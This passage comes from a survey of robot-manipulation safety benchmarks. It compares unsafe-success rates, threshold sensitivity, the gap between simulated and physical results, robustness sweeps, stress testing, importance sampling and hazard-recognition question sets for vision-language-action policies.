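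In 27 of the tasks, the hazard is present in the starting scene. In another 40, it arises during the task, for example when the robot has to carry a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. In the remaining 30, the hazard is in what the robot leaves behind, such as an orange that rolls off its plate. For these, the simulation keeps running for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal.

Four policies attempted each task 30 times, without training on the benchmark. They succeeded in 33.7% of rollouts but succeeded safely in only 9.8%, so 70.84% of successes were unsafe. The unsafe share of successes was about 87% for hazards in the starting scene, 51% for hazards on the way and 84% for hazards left behind. Hazards in the starting scene are probably difficult because the robot has to add a step that the instruction doesn't mention.

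People who watched 240 of the videos confirmed about 96% of the violations that the software flagged, and the software caught about 99% of the violations they saw. This agreement is weaker evidence for very brief contacts, which a person can easily miss on video.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, subtract damage from each object's health score at every step instead of checking rules. For contact forces, the software first computes a load that can weight sudden blows and steady squeezing differently, because a paper cup survives a fall better than a tight grip. The damage is then:

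damage = rate × max(0, load − threshold)

Heat and liquid damage work the same way, using the number of degrees outside an object's safe range and the number of liquid particles touching it. A fragile object has a low threshold and a high rate. Suppose a glass has a threshold of 40 and a rate of 0.5. A blow with a load of 60 for one step reduces its health by 10 points. A squeeze with a load of 45 reduces it by 2.5 points per step, so after 20 steps the glass has lost half its health.

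They tested a version of GR00T on eight tasks without further training.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera | 8% | 4% |

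On average, GR00T completed 60% of its attempts but completed only 11% without damage, so about 82% of its completions damaged something. This measure is strict because any damage counts, so a robot that pushed a door slightly too hard would fail just as one that tore the door off would.

Peng and colleagues designed 200 household tasks in which success and safety are separate requirements, such as closing a jar before lifting it or taking an object from a crowded table without toppling anything. They trained four policies on safe demonstrations of these tasks and ran each policy 600 times under the conditions it was trained for. Depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule. π0 and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of all runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

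### Policies that look safe because they do little

Before this training, three of the same policies completed almost no tasks but had no violation in 78–83% of rollouts, largely because they often didn't touch any task object.

The next table gives figures from Peng and colleagues for two of these policies before and after training.

| Policy | Touched a task object | Broke a rule, if it touched one | Broke a rule, all rollouts |
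|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before training | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| π0.5, after training | 84% | 21% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA, before training | 33% | 51% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, after training | 89% | 42% | 37% |

Training made SmolVLA safer each time it handled an object, but its overall violation rate more than doubled. The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen, because it reflects how much damage the robot would do. The middle column is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the robot's handling has improved.

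Inaction can also distort comparisons in SafeStage. GR00T N1.7 left an unsafe final scene in only 39% of the relevant rollouts, the lowest rate of the four policies. But it completed only 10.6% of tasks overall, so it often failed before placing anything. Fan and colleagues checked for the same problem and found little of it. In 70 of their 81 combinations of policy and task set, the robot touched something in every rollout.

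### Why the unsafe share varies so much

| Study | Tasks | Policies trained for the benchmark | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 200 purpose-built | Yes | 6–21% |
| Fan and colleagues, LIBERO | 40 existing | Yes | 16–25% |
| Fan and colleagues, RoboCasa365 | 18 existing | Yes | 38–56% |
| Luo and colleagues | 97 purpose-built | No | 71% |
| Balaji and colleagues | 8 purpose-built | No | 82% |

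Some of the variation comes from the mix of tasks. The low figures from Peng and colleagues depend heavily on one type of task, taking an object from a cluttered table. No policy broke a rule on those tasks, and they account for about 70% of all successes. Without them, the unsafe share of successes is 20% for π0.5, 52% for π0, 76% for GR00T N1.6 and 92% for SmolVLA, although SmolVLA had only 13 successes left. The study could therefore have reported figures as high as those from SafeStage if it had included fewer of these tasks.

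Violation rates also depend on the rules for counting violations. On the single-skill tasks in RoboCasa365, Huang and colleagues found violations in 12% of rollouts. Fan and colleagues found them in about 52% of rollouts on the same kind of task, averaged over the same five policies. The most likely reason for the difference is how the two groups treat brief contact. Huang and colleagues ignore forbidden contact that lasts a second or less, while Fan and colleagues count a single time step (a twentieth of a second) above 200 newtons. When Fan and colleagues instead required two steps in a row above the limit, 30% of the force violations on RoboCasa365 disappeared, along with 64% of those on LIBERO.

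The numerical limits also have a large effect. Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with different limits and averaged the results over all policies.

| Limits | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit of 100 newtons | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Standard limits (200 newtons) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 500 newtons | 10.5% | 25.5% |
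| All limits relaxed | 2.4% | 19.0% |

Changing only the force limit moves the RoboCasa365 figure for unsafe success from 71% to 26%. Neither figure is the true rate, because nobody has measured how much force real versions of the simulated cupboards and cups would withstand.

Fan and colleagues argue that policy rankings are more stable than the percentages. Under moderate changes to the limits, the best policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. But in 33 of the 90, the change altered no score, such as when it raised a torque limit that no policy reached. In the other 57, the best policy stayed the same 39 times. With a force limit of 500 newtons, the safest policy changed on all five task sets. A buyer choosing between two policies with similar safety scores should therefore check whether their order depends on the force limit.

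Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the limits. On 26 of the 58 tasks that at least three policies could do, all of those policies had some unsafe successes. On four tasks, even the safest policy broke a rule in more than half of its successes. No policy ever moved an object from a drawer to the counter without breaking a rule. Either the task requires contact that the rules forbid, or all the policies learned the same unsafe behavior.

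Recordings of people steering the robot could help settle this. When Huang and colleagues applied their own rules to such recordings from RoboCasa365, people broke 0.73% of the rules that applied, while the policies broke 6.6%. Most violations of those rules are therefore avoidable. Scoring the same recordings with Fan and colleagues' rules would be an easy way to find out whether anyone can do the drawer task within those limits.

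A simulator's settings can also hide violations. VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for robots that follow written directions through a building, found that collisions can go unnoticed when the simulator lets a robot slide along a wall. With this setting, a robot that scrapes along a corridor wall still reaches its destination and looks as competent as one that avoided the walls.

LIBERO-Safety includes safety in its success condition, according to Fan and colleagues, so an attempt that reaches the goal unsafely counts as a failure. Its success rates therefore aren't comparable with those on ordinary LIBERO tasks.

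### Whether success and safety are really separate

Several of these papers conclude that success and safety are separate qualities. Their own data show that the two are related, though loosely.

Fan and colleagues compared 76 combinations of policy and task set. The combination with the higher success rate was also safer in about three-quarters of comparisons. Most of this pattern comes from the tasks, since hard tasks lower both scores. Within a single task set, the more successful policy was safer in only about two-thirds of comparisons.

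Failures are also more dangerous than successes. In the same data, 58% of failed rollouts broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. Huang and colleagues found that the risk per triggering event was 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed rollouts, so the difference isn't only because failed rollouts last longer.

If these rates stayed fixed, a policy that succeeded more often would also be safer. At a success rate of 50%, violations would occur in 40% of rollouts (half of 22% plus half of 58%). At 90%, they would occur in about 26%. But on RoboCasa365 the overall safety rate barely changed as success rates rose from 43% to 82%, so the stronger policies must have been completing additional tasks unsafely.

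Huang and colleagues also found correlations of opposite sign on two benchmarks. On LIBERO, more successful policies had far fewer violations per triggering event, with a correlation of −0.99 across seven policies. With so few policies, one weak policy can heavily influence the correlation, and OpenVLA had by far the most collisions. On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that more successful policies were less safe, but chance could easily produce that result with only five policies.

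Their best evidence that success can change without a matching change in safety comes from training one policy, GR00T N1.5, in three different ways. Its success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per triggering event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, but the kinds of violation changed. Training that included demonstrations of the test tasks made grasps steadier, but the robot more often failed to get food or liquid into its container. On tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful rollouts had more violations per triggering event than rollouts overall (about 0.10 against 0.06).

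*RoboEval*, a benchmark for two-armed robots, recorded success and several measures of how a robot moves, and success rate separated the policies best. That is a good reason to report success first when policies differ widely in ability, but it doesn't show that success rate predicts damage. Success rate is also less useful once scores approach the maximum, as they have on LIBERO, where policies with success rates between 94% and 98% differ by 10 percentage points in safety.

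### Safety instructions and safety training

Adding safety instructions to the prompt is the easiest way to try to make a policy safer, and it has worked badly so far. Luo and colleagues added a sentence telling the robot to complete the task safely and avoid unnecessary hazards. The share of successes that were unsafe barely changed, from 70.84% to 69.98%. They then described the specific hazard, for example by telling the robot not to move the coffee can until it had moved the bottle. With these instructions, success fell from 33.7% to 22.0%, safe success fell from 9.8% to 5.9%, and the unsafe share of successes rose to 73.16%.

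Huang and colleagues found a similar result with a version of GR00T N1.5. A short safety prompt reduced its success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%, and a long one listing eight kinds of hazard reduced it to 6.9%. Even with the long prompt, the share of rollouts with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. These policies learned from short commands, so a paragraph of warnings probably interferes with the task more than it helps them avoid hazards.

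Training policies with the safety rule in the instruction is more promising, but the results are inconsistent. When Peng and colleagues did this with the rule in plain English, the share of π0.5's rollouts without a violation rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on tasks that involved stacking objects. These figures count only rollouts in which π0.5 touched something.

Fan and colleagues trained on the safety scores themselves. They ran the π0.5 policy 1,600 times on the ten LIBERO tasks that vary only the layout. It succeeded 1,577 times and broke a rule in 202 of those successes, almost always by pushing another object. They then formed 607 pairs of rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting scene, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Success scores alone could not have ranked the rollouts in a pair, because both succeeded.

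Averaged over three training runs, the share of rollouts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test used new starting scenes but the same tasks and rules as training, so the policy may have learned to avoid a few particular objects rather than to act safely in general. The method also needs at least one safe success to learn from, and for some starting scenes π0.5 never produced one.

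Damage scores can improve training in other ways too. Balaji and colleagues showed operators a health bar for each object while they recorded demonstrations and, in a separate test, removed demonstrations in which any object's health fell below 95. Both methods produced safer policies. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully in every rollout, but safely in only 35% of them. In another experiment, penalizing damage during trial-and-error training raised the rate of safe success at moving a cup of water from 20% to 100%.

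Adding more safe demonstrations may not make a robot safer. Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on tasks that involved putting objects into a drawer, using 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. The model broke a rule in 35%, 32%, 42% and 30%, respectively, of the rollouts in which it touched something. Safe success stayed below 4% throughout. They suggest that the robot needs to see near-failures and recoveries, which flawless demonstrations leave out.

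### Small tests on physical robots

Three of the studies also ran trials on physical arms. Fan and colleagues trained SmolVLA to pick up four packaged items and put them in a box with the inexpensive SO-101 arm. It succeeded in 26 of 40 trials, but four of those successes were unsafe because the item slipped or fell too early, though it still ended up in the box. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of successes that were unsafe is 6–34%. One of the researchers judged every trial from video, using only two of the eight kinds of rule. The trials show that unsafe successes occur outside simulation, but give only a rough estimate of how often.

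Applying all the rules on a physical arm would take more equipment. The rules require nine measurements. A typical arm's own hardware provides three directly, and another five need calibration. The last, how far the robot has moved other objects, needs external cameras or trackers.

Balaji and colleagues tested whether their safer training carries over to a Franka arm. The tasks were putting a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. They ran 20 trials in total for each policy.

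| Policy trained on | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations recorded without damage feedback | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Demonstrations filtered by object health | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The difference between 1 safe completion and 13 is far too large to be due to chance. But the policies were given the exact positions of the objects, so the trials didn't test whether a robot could detect the laptop from camera images.

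The most worrying result comes from Peng and colleagues, who ran three policies in roughly matching scenes in simulation and on a physical Franka arm. They compared 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions, with 30 attempts at each in simulation and 30 on the arm. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates.

The largest gap in unsafe successes between simulation and the physical arm occurred when π0.5 took objects from clutter after the researchers had changed the target's colour or position. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of trials and never broke a rule. On the physical arm, it succeeded in 27 of 30 trials (90%), but 14 of those successes were unsafe. The simulation therefore underestimated both how often π0.5 would succeed and how often it would do so unsafely.

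Some of the disagreement may arise because a person judged the physical trials by eye while software judged the simulated ones, and because the scenes matched only approximately. Even so, these trials do not support using simulated violation rates to predict how often a physical robot will cause harm.

### Hazards missing from the simulations

These benchmarks mostly contain objects, furniture and a robot but no people, so they can't show how often a robot would hit someone or how badly it would hurt them. A policy that keeps every contact with the furniture below 200 newtons could still hit a person's face with about three times the ISO limit of 65 newtons. Unlike a cupboard, a person may also reach for the same cup as the robot or walk into its path.

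The results also don't include exposure, so nobody can convert them into a risk of injury. Luo and colleagues chose tasks with an unsafe shortcut, so their 71% doesn't estimate how often a household robot would succeed unsafely on an ordinary day.

These benchmarks also run too few trials to detect rare accidents reliably. If a policy completes 30 rollouts of a task without a violation, its true violation rate could still be nearly 10%. A policy that started a fire once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly pass every test described here, even if the benchmark had a rule about fire.

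Adding people to the simulation would require a model of how they move and react. If simulated people always stepped aside, a robot that made no effort to avoid them would look safe. A robot that waits for people to move would never finish its task if they stayed still.

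## Simulation studies that change the conditions or search for failures

A policy that reliably puts away glasses in a kitchen may fail there after someone moves the camera. Researchers call a difference between training and test conditions a *distribution shift*. A *sweep* changes one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, and records how far the success rate falls. A *search* uses a program to look for conditions that make the policy fail.

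### How far success falls when one condition changes

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven conditions of the standard LIBERO tasks and tested ten policies without retraining them. The table gives success rates for two policies and the average drop in success rate across all ten.

| What changed | Size of the change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
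| External camera | Up to twice as far away, 15–75° around the scene, or turned 2–10° | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | Joint positions shifted by 0.1–0.5 | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
| Image quality | Blur and similar distortions | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
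| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background | New wall and table textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |

Moving the camera 75° around the scene gives a policy a view it has never had, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A second camera on the wrist helps a lot. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 16.8% of rollouts when the external camera moved.

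LIBERO-Plus never moves the wrist camera, though. In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues moved each camera separately while policies put a banana, or a banana and a cube, in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of rollouts when the external camera moved and 60% when the wrist camera did. It succeeded in 95% when object positions changed by up to 20 centimetres, and in 62.5% when they changed by up to 30. The paper describes the policies as robust to lighting, which is true of π0.5 but not of π0. π0 succeeded in 70% of rollouts in dim light and in none with strong shadows or overexposure.

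In RoboLab, π0.5 had the highest success rate of the five policies, 28.0% across all 120 tasks. Vaguer instructions reduced it to 15.3%.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. The best policy originally tested succeeded on 69.6% of the finished benchmark's 10,030 variants, about 28 points below its score on the unchanged tasks. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about 10 points below its score on the unchanged tasks, and 85.7% for π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a policy trained only on standard LIBERO.

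Some of the measured drops come from a fault in the benchmark. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO-Plus appends its own settings, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 84.7% of its instructions. Removing this text raised the success rate of one version of the small policy SmolVLA from 7.3% to 59.0% on the object tasks. Eight of the ten policies tested changed by at most 8.2 points, so the fault matters mainly for comparisons that include SmolVLA.

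### Whether the policies memorised their tasks

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that policies score over 90% on LIBERO largely by replaying memorised movements. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the robot's movement.

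The scores follow the same pattern as these individual examples. OpenVLA and π0 failed almost completely when objects were moved or the task changed, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with objects moved. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) repeated the test on newer policies with a corrected version of the benchmark. On the object tasks, swapping positions reduced one policy's success rate from 98.6% to 18.2% and another's from 95.6% to zero. Rewording the instruction made almost no difference to either.

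A policy can reach a high LIBERO score without understanding language. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model that received a code for each task instead of the instruction. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four groups of tasks. A high score therefore doesn't require broader skills, though other high-scoring policies may have them.

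Jiang and colleagues also argue that the drops on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO may reflect weak generalisation rather than memorisation, because both benchmarks use conditions outside the training data. Their own test uses conditions within the range of the training data. In CALVIN, where the robot attempts five tasks in a row, the blocks start in many positions during training but always in the same ones during the test. With new positions drawn from the training range, the policy X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks instead of 4.17. On LIBERO, redrawing the starting scenes changed success by less than a point.

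The LIBERO result is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because the standard starting scenes hardly vary. In six of the ten object tasks, the target always starts in the same place. Ide and colleagues moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only placements where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time, so the task was still possible. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, while π0.5's fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%.

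Memorisation therefore seems to explain X-VLA's failures here well but π0.5's poorly. π0.5's result also depends on how often it receives a new camera image. It succeeded on 89.5% of the placements when it made ten movements between images, but on only 40.2% of the same placements with its default of fifty.

The evidence is also mixed on whether policies use the language instruction. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the object tasks when the instruction was blank. But when Ide and colleagues gave other policies the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the policies completed the requested task in 76–99% of rollouts and never completed the original one. The results probably differ because Ide and colleagues used ten tasks that share one scene, so the image alone doesn't reveal which task to do.

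### Robustness as distance to collapse

A sweep can also measure how much change a policy tolerates. The researcher chooses a minimum success rate and reports the smallest change from normal conditions that takes the policy below it. This margin is in degrees, pixels or seconds. It is based on the policy's success rate over many rollouts, whereas the margins for force or distance describe how close a single rollout came to a limit.

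*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, with 200 rollouts per strength. The next table uses these results to estimate the strength of change at which two of the policies, π0.5 and TBD-VLA, fall to 50% success, assuming that success varies linearly between tested strengths. Without any change, π0.5 had a success rate of 97.0% and TBD-VLA 95.5%.

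| Change | π0.5 falls to 50% at | TBD-VLA falls to 50% at |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 7 pixels | More than 15 pixels |
| Delay before each movement | 0.20 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| Camera turned and moved | 9° and 2.6 cm | 15° and 4.9 cm |
| Part of the image covered | 17% | 12% |
| Missing readings of the robot's own position | Never, even with all missing | Between 10% and 50% missing |

TBD-VLA and π0.5 perform almost equally on the standard tasks, but TBD-VLA tolerates at least twice as much motion blur, and π0.5 keeps working without readings of the robot's own position. TBD-VLA is therefore probably the better choice for a robot with a fast-moving camera, and π0.5 for one with an unreliable joint sensor.

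These margins are approximate. Each success rate has a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, enough to shift π0.5's blur margin by about a pixel. The comparison with unchanged rollouts is a larger source of doubt. Image compression so light that a person would barely notice it lowered the success rates of most of the policies by 22 to 34 points. Adding one object to the scene lowered π0.5's success rate by about 21 points, but adding five lowered it by only 4. Some other difference between the changed and unchanged rollouts may be lowering the scores, in which case the true margins are wider.

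Zhou and colleagues also measured how success changed with the distance an object was moved. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed completely at about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit, so readers can use the figures to rank the policies but can't tell whether a policy could handle a cup being moved 10 centimetres.

Distances have an advantage over percentages because the size of a drop depends on how strong the researchers made each change. Guo, Wu and colleagues found in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* that policies were most sensitive to disturbed movements. But Chen and colleagues found that disturbed movements did less damage than poor images, altered instructions or wrong position readings. Both findings can be right if one group used stronger disturbances.

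For safety, the threshold should be a violation rate instead of a success rate. Success can stay high while the robot starts knocking things over, as Peng and colleagues saw on a physical arm after changing the target's colour or position. The LIBERO variants described here score only success, so their results don't show at what point violations begin.

### When several conditions change together

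Margins measured for one change at a time are too optimistic if the changes make each other's effects worse. Suppose poor lighting alone leaves 80% of a policy's successes intact, and a moved camera alone leaves 50%. If the effects were independent, both together would leave 40%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts for each pair, and the policy consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent.

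Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add changes cumulatively in *LIBERO-X*. They trained five policies on 2,520 new demonstrations and tested them at five levels.

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | Average of five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object position | 65.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% | 29.6% |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures and sizes, and unfamiliar objects | 24.1% | 11.5% |
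| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% |

The rewording at level 5 lowers the average success rate by only about 3 points, but that is more than a quarter of the successes left at level 4. Because every level keeps the earlier changes, the table can't show how much rewording alone would lower the success rate.

Wang and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, a much larger dataset than their own. It scored 0.9% at level 1, compared with 29.0% after training on their dataset. They attribute the difference to variety, since LIBERO-Plus mostly shows the same recorded movements in altered scenes. However, their own demonstrations come from scenes very similar to those at level 1, so familiarity may explain much of the gap.

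No sweep can cover every combination. Seven conditions with ten values each make ten million combinations, before counting anything that changes during the rollout.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For a robot that hands someone a glass, it would work like this:

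1. Engineers define the failure, for example the gripper hitting the person's hand.
2. They list the random elements of the simulation, such as camera errors and hand movements, and give each possible value a probability.
3. At every step, a search program chooses these values instead of leaving them to chance.
4. The program earns a large bonus if the robot fails. If the robot doesn't fail, the program loses points according to how far the robot was from failing. It also loses points for every unlikely value it chose.
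5. The program adjusts its choices and tries again, often thousands of times, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or a tree search.

The penalty for unlikely values keeps the search from finding only absurd accidents. Suppose the camera's errors follow a bell curve, and the penalty for an error of z standard deviations is z²/2. Suppose also that the robot hits the hand after either one error of 4 standard deviations or four consecutive errors of 1 standard deviation each. The single large error has a penalty of 8, while the four small ones have a total penalty of 2. The search therefore favors the four small errors, which are about 400 times as likely (e⁶).

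Most rollouts don't end in failure, so the search uses the distance in step 4 to move towards near misses. The robustness value ρ from signal temporal logic can serve as this distance. Engineers call a search for rollouts with ρ below zero *falsification*.

*From Mystery to Mastery* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method to learned policies, using reinforcement learning to find scene changes that make a robot arm fail. Its program represents each condition as a point in a space where similar conditions lie close together, so it can also estimate the risk of failure in conditions it hasn't tried.

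A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The program may have kept searching the same region, or the engineers may have left the relevant hazard out of step 2.

### Estimating a one-in-100,000 failure

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a rare failure happens by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Each rollout has a weight:

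weight = probability of its conditions in real use / probability of its conditions in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed rollouts, divided by the number of all rollouts.

Suppose someone bumps the robot's arm in 1 of every 1,000 placements. The robot drops the glass in 1% of those cases and never otherwise, so the true rate is one drop in 100,000 placements. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million rollouts to see 50 drops.

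Now suppose the simulator bumps the arm in half of 10,000 rollouts. The robot drops the glass about 50 times in the 5,000 rollouts with a bump. Each of these has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is:

50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

With 50 observed drops, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 drops per 100,000 placements. The test needed 1/500 as many rollouts as ordinary testing.

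This saving depends on the assumption that the robot never drops the glass without a bump. Five thousand rollouts with no bump and no drop can't establish that. By the rule of three, the drop rate in ordinary placements could still be as high as 60 in 100,000, which is 60 times the whole estimate. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 in those placements would take about 300,000 rollouts without a drop. Importance sampling works best when engineers have good reasons, independent of the test, to know where the failures are.

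Engineers often don't know which conditions to favour. The *cross-entropy method* finds them by running a batch of rollouts, keeping those that came closest to failure, and making similar conditions more common in each new batch. Even with this method, if the simulator changes the odds at hundreds of steps in a long rollout, the weights multiply, and a handful of rollouts can determine the whole estimate.

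### Predicting which conditions will cause failures

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts which conditions will lower a policy's success rate without running the policy in them, which should take less effort than testing each one. The method starts with camera images from ordinary conditions and uses an image-editing model to change the lighting, the background or the objects on the table. A detector built for the policy then measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to that policy. The more unfamiliar they are, the lower the predicted success rate.

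They checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials covering 12 changed conditions. The predicted and measured success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to help decide which conditions to test first or where to collect more training data, but far too rough to support a claim about rare accidents. Edited images also can't reveal failures caused by a slippery glass or a heavier jar.

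Results from other policies can also help predict how difficult a condition will be. Fei and colleagues sorted the variants in LIBERO-Plus into five difficulty levels by how well four policies did on them. But policies often have different weaknesses, so a condition that is easy for those four could still cause another to fail. Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over three strengths of motion blur, one policy kept 69% of its normal success rate and another kept 2%.

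In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues use a neural network after the rollouts to estimate which conditions were most common among the successes. Successful rollouts clustered where the wrist camera was close to its usual position and the object was about half a metre from the robot. This result can guide later tests, but it depends on which conditions the researchers sampled. If they had placed most objects half a metre away, most successes would be at that distance too.

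### How often the failures would happen in use

Critics of failure searches object that a thorough search can find a failure in almost any robot without showing how often it would happen. For example, a search might find that a robot drops a glass only when the sun is low, the floor is wet and a child is pulling on the robot, but those conditions may never occur together in practice.

Sweeps have the same problem, because their averages depend on how many rollouts each condition gets. Chen and colleagues weight all 22 changes equally and note that a real workplace would have its own mix. In their results, π0.5 succeeded in 56.2% of rollouts with image problems and 67.6% of those with control problems such as delays, while TBD-VLA succeeded in 60.9% and 62.8%. TBD-VLA would lead by 61% to 57% if nine in ten disturbances affected the images and the rest affected control, but π0.5 would lead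 by 66% to 63% if those proportions were reversed.

Reweighting answers the objection only if someone knows how common each condition is. In the glass example, the same 10,000 rollouts support very different conclusions:

| How often someone bumps the arm | Weight of a rollout with a bump | Estimated drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 placements | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 placements | 0.002 | 1 in 100,000 |
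| 1 in 10,000 placements | 0.0002 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Researchers have better data on the conditions self-driving cars face than on those household robots face. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) based its simulated drivers on recordings of highway traffic and estimated the rate of dangerous events 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling. The same approach for household robots would require comparable records of how often people bump them, block their cameras or leave knives on the counter.

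Until such records exist, researchers can report the failure rate within each condition, such as one drop in 100 bumps, without estimating how often bumps happen. A hospital and a warehouse could then each apply their own bump frequency. A failure found by a search is also useful to know about without a frequency if it is severe and its cause is ordinary. For example, a developer who learns that the robot drops boiling soup whenever someone touches its arm can fix the fault without knowing exactly how many touches occur per day.

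## Experiments on whether AI models recognise physical hazards

A robot can carry out an instruction smoothly and still hurt someone, because the request was dangerous or because something in the room made it so. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The arm may move the same way in both cases, so low-level limits on speed and force would allow either. To avoid the burn, the model has to recognise the hazard and act accordingly.

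Researchers have tested this with written questions, with pictures, with simulated robots and with physical arms. Models do best on the written questions.

### Questions about injuries

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the term *semantic action safety* for respecting physical safety constraints in surroundings nobody has arranged in advance. The paper came with a set of questions called ASIMOV. Some describe situations based on US injury records, and others show an image and ask about its dangers.

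The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), this version covers rare injuries better than the first and adds computer-generated videos and tasks with physical constraints. In one type of question, the model is given only the scenario and has to pick the most likely of several injuries. In others, it has to judge how severe the injury would be, or what a given action would lead to.

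*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which presents ASIMOV-2.0, found that leading models performed differently on text than on other kinds of input. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at following safety constraints. The stated hope is that closing the remaining gaps will let AI systems meet standards such as ISO 13849-1.

A good score on a question set falls far short of showing that a robot meets performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. A robot that made one safety judgement a minute would make 60 million in that time, and at most one could be dangerously wrong. By the rule of three, showing this with questions would take about 180 million correct answers in a row.

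Every language model tested in a study described by Lindahl (2025) also failed in written scenarios. The scenarios covered everyday robot tasks, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult, and some of the instructions openly or implicitly involved physical harm, abuse or crime. The researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

### Judging collisions from pictures

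A written scenario includes the person's location, but a model that monitors a robot has to work out from camera images whether the robot's body is about to touch something.

In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) use TouchSafeBench to test whether models recognise current and imminent collisions. They simulated 2,940 episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm shares a home with a person. The model sees images from three moments in an episode. In one task, it classifies the robot as moving safely, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it predicts whether either kind of collision is about to happen, usually within a second. The correct answers come from the simulator's contact records, and near misses count as safe.

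The main score is *Macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. Each F1 score combines the share of clips with that correct answer that the model identified and the share of times the model was right when it gave that answer. Each answer is correct for a third of the clips, so a model that always answered "safe" would score 17%, and one that guessed at random would score about 33%.

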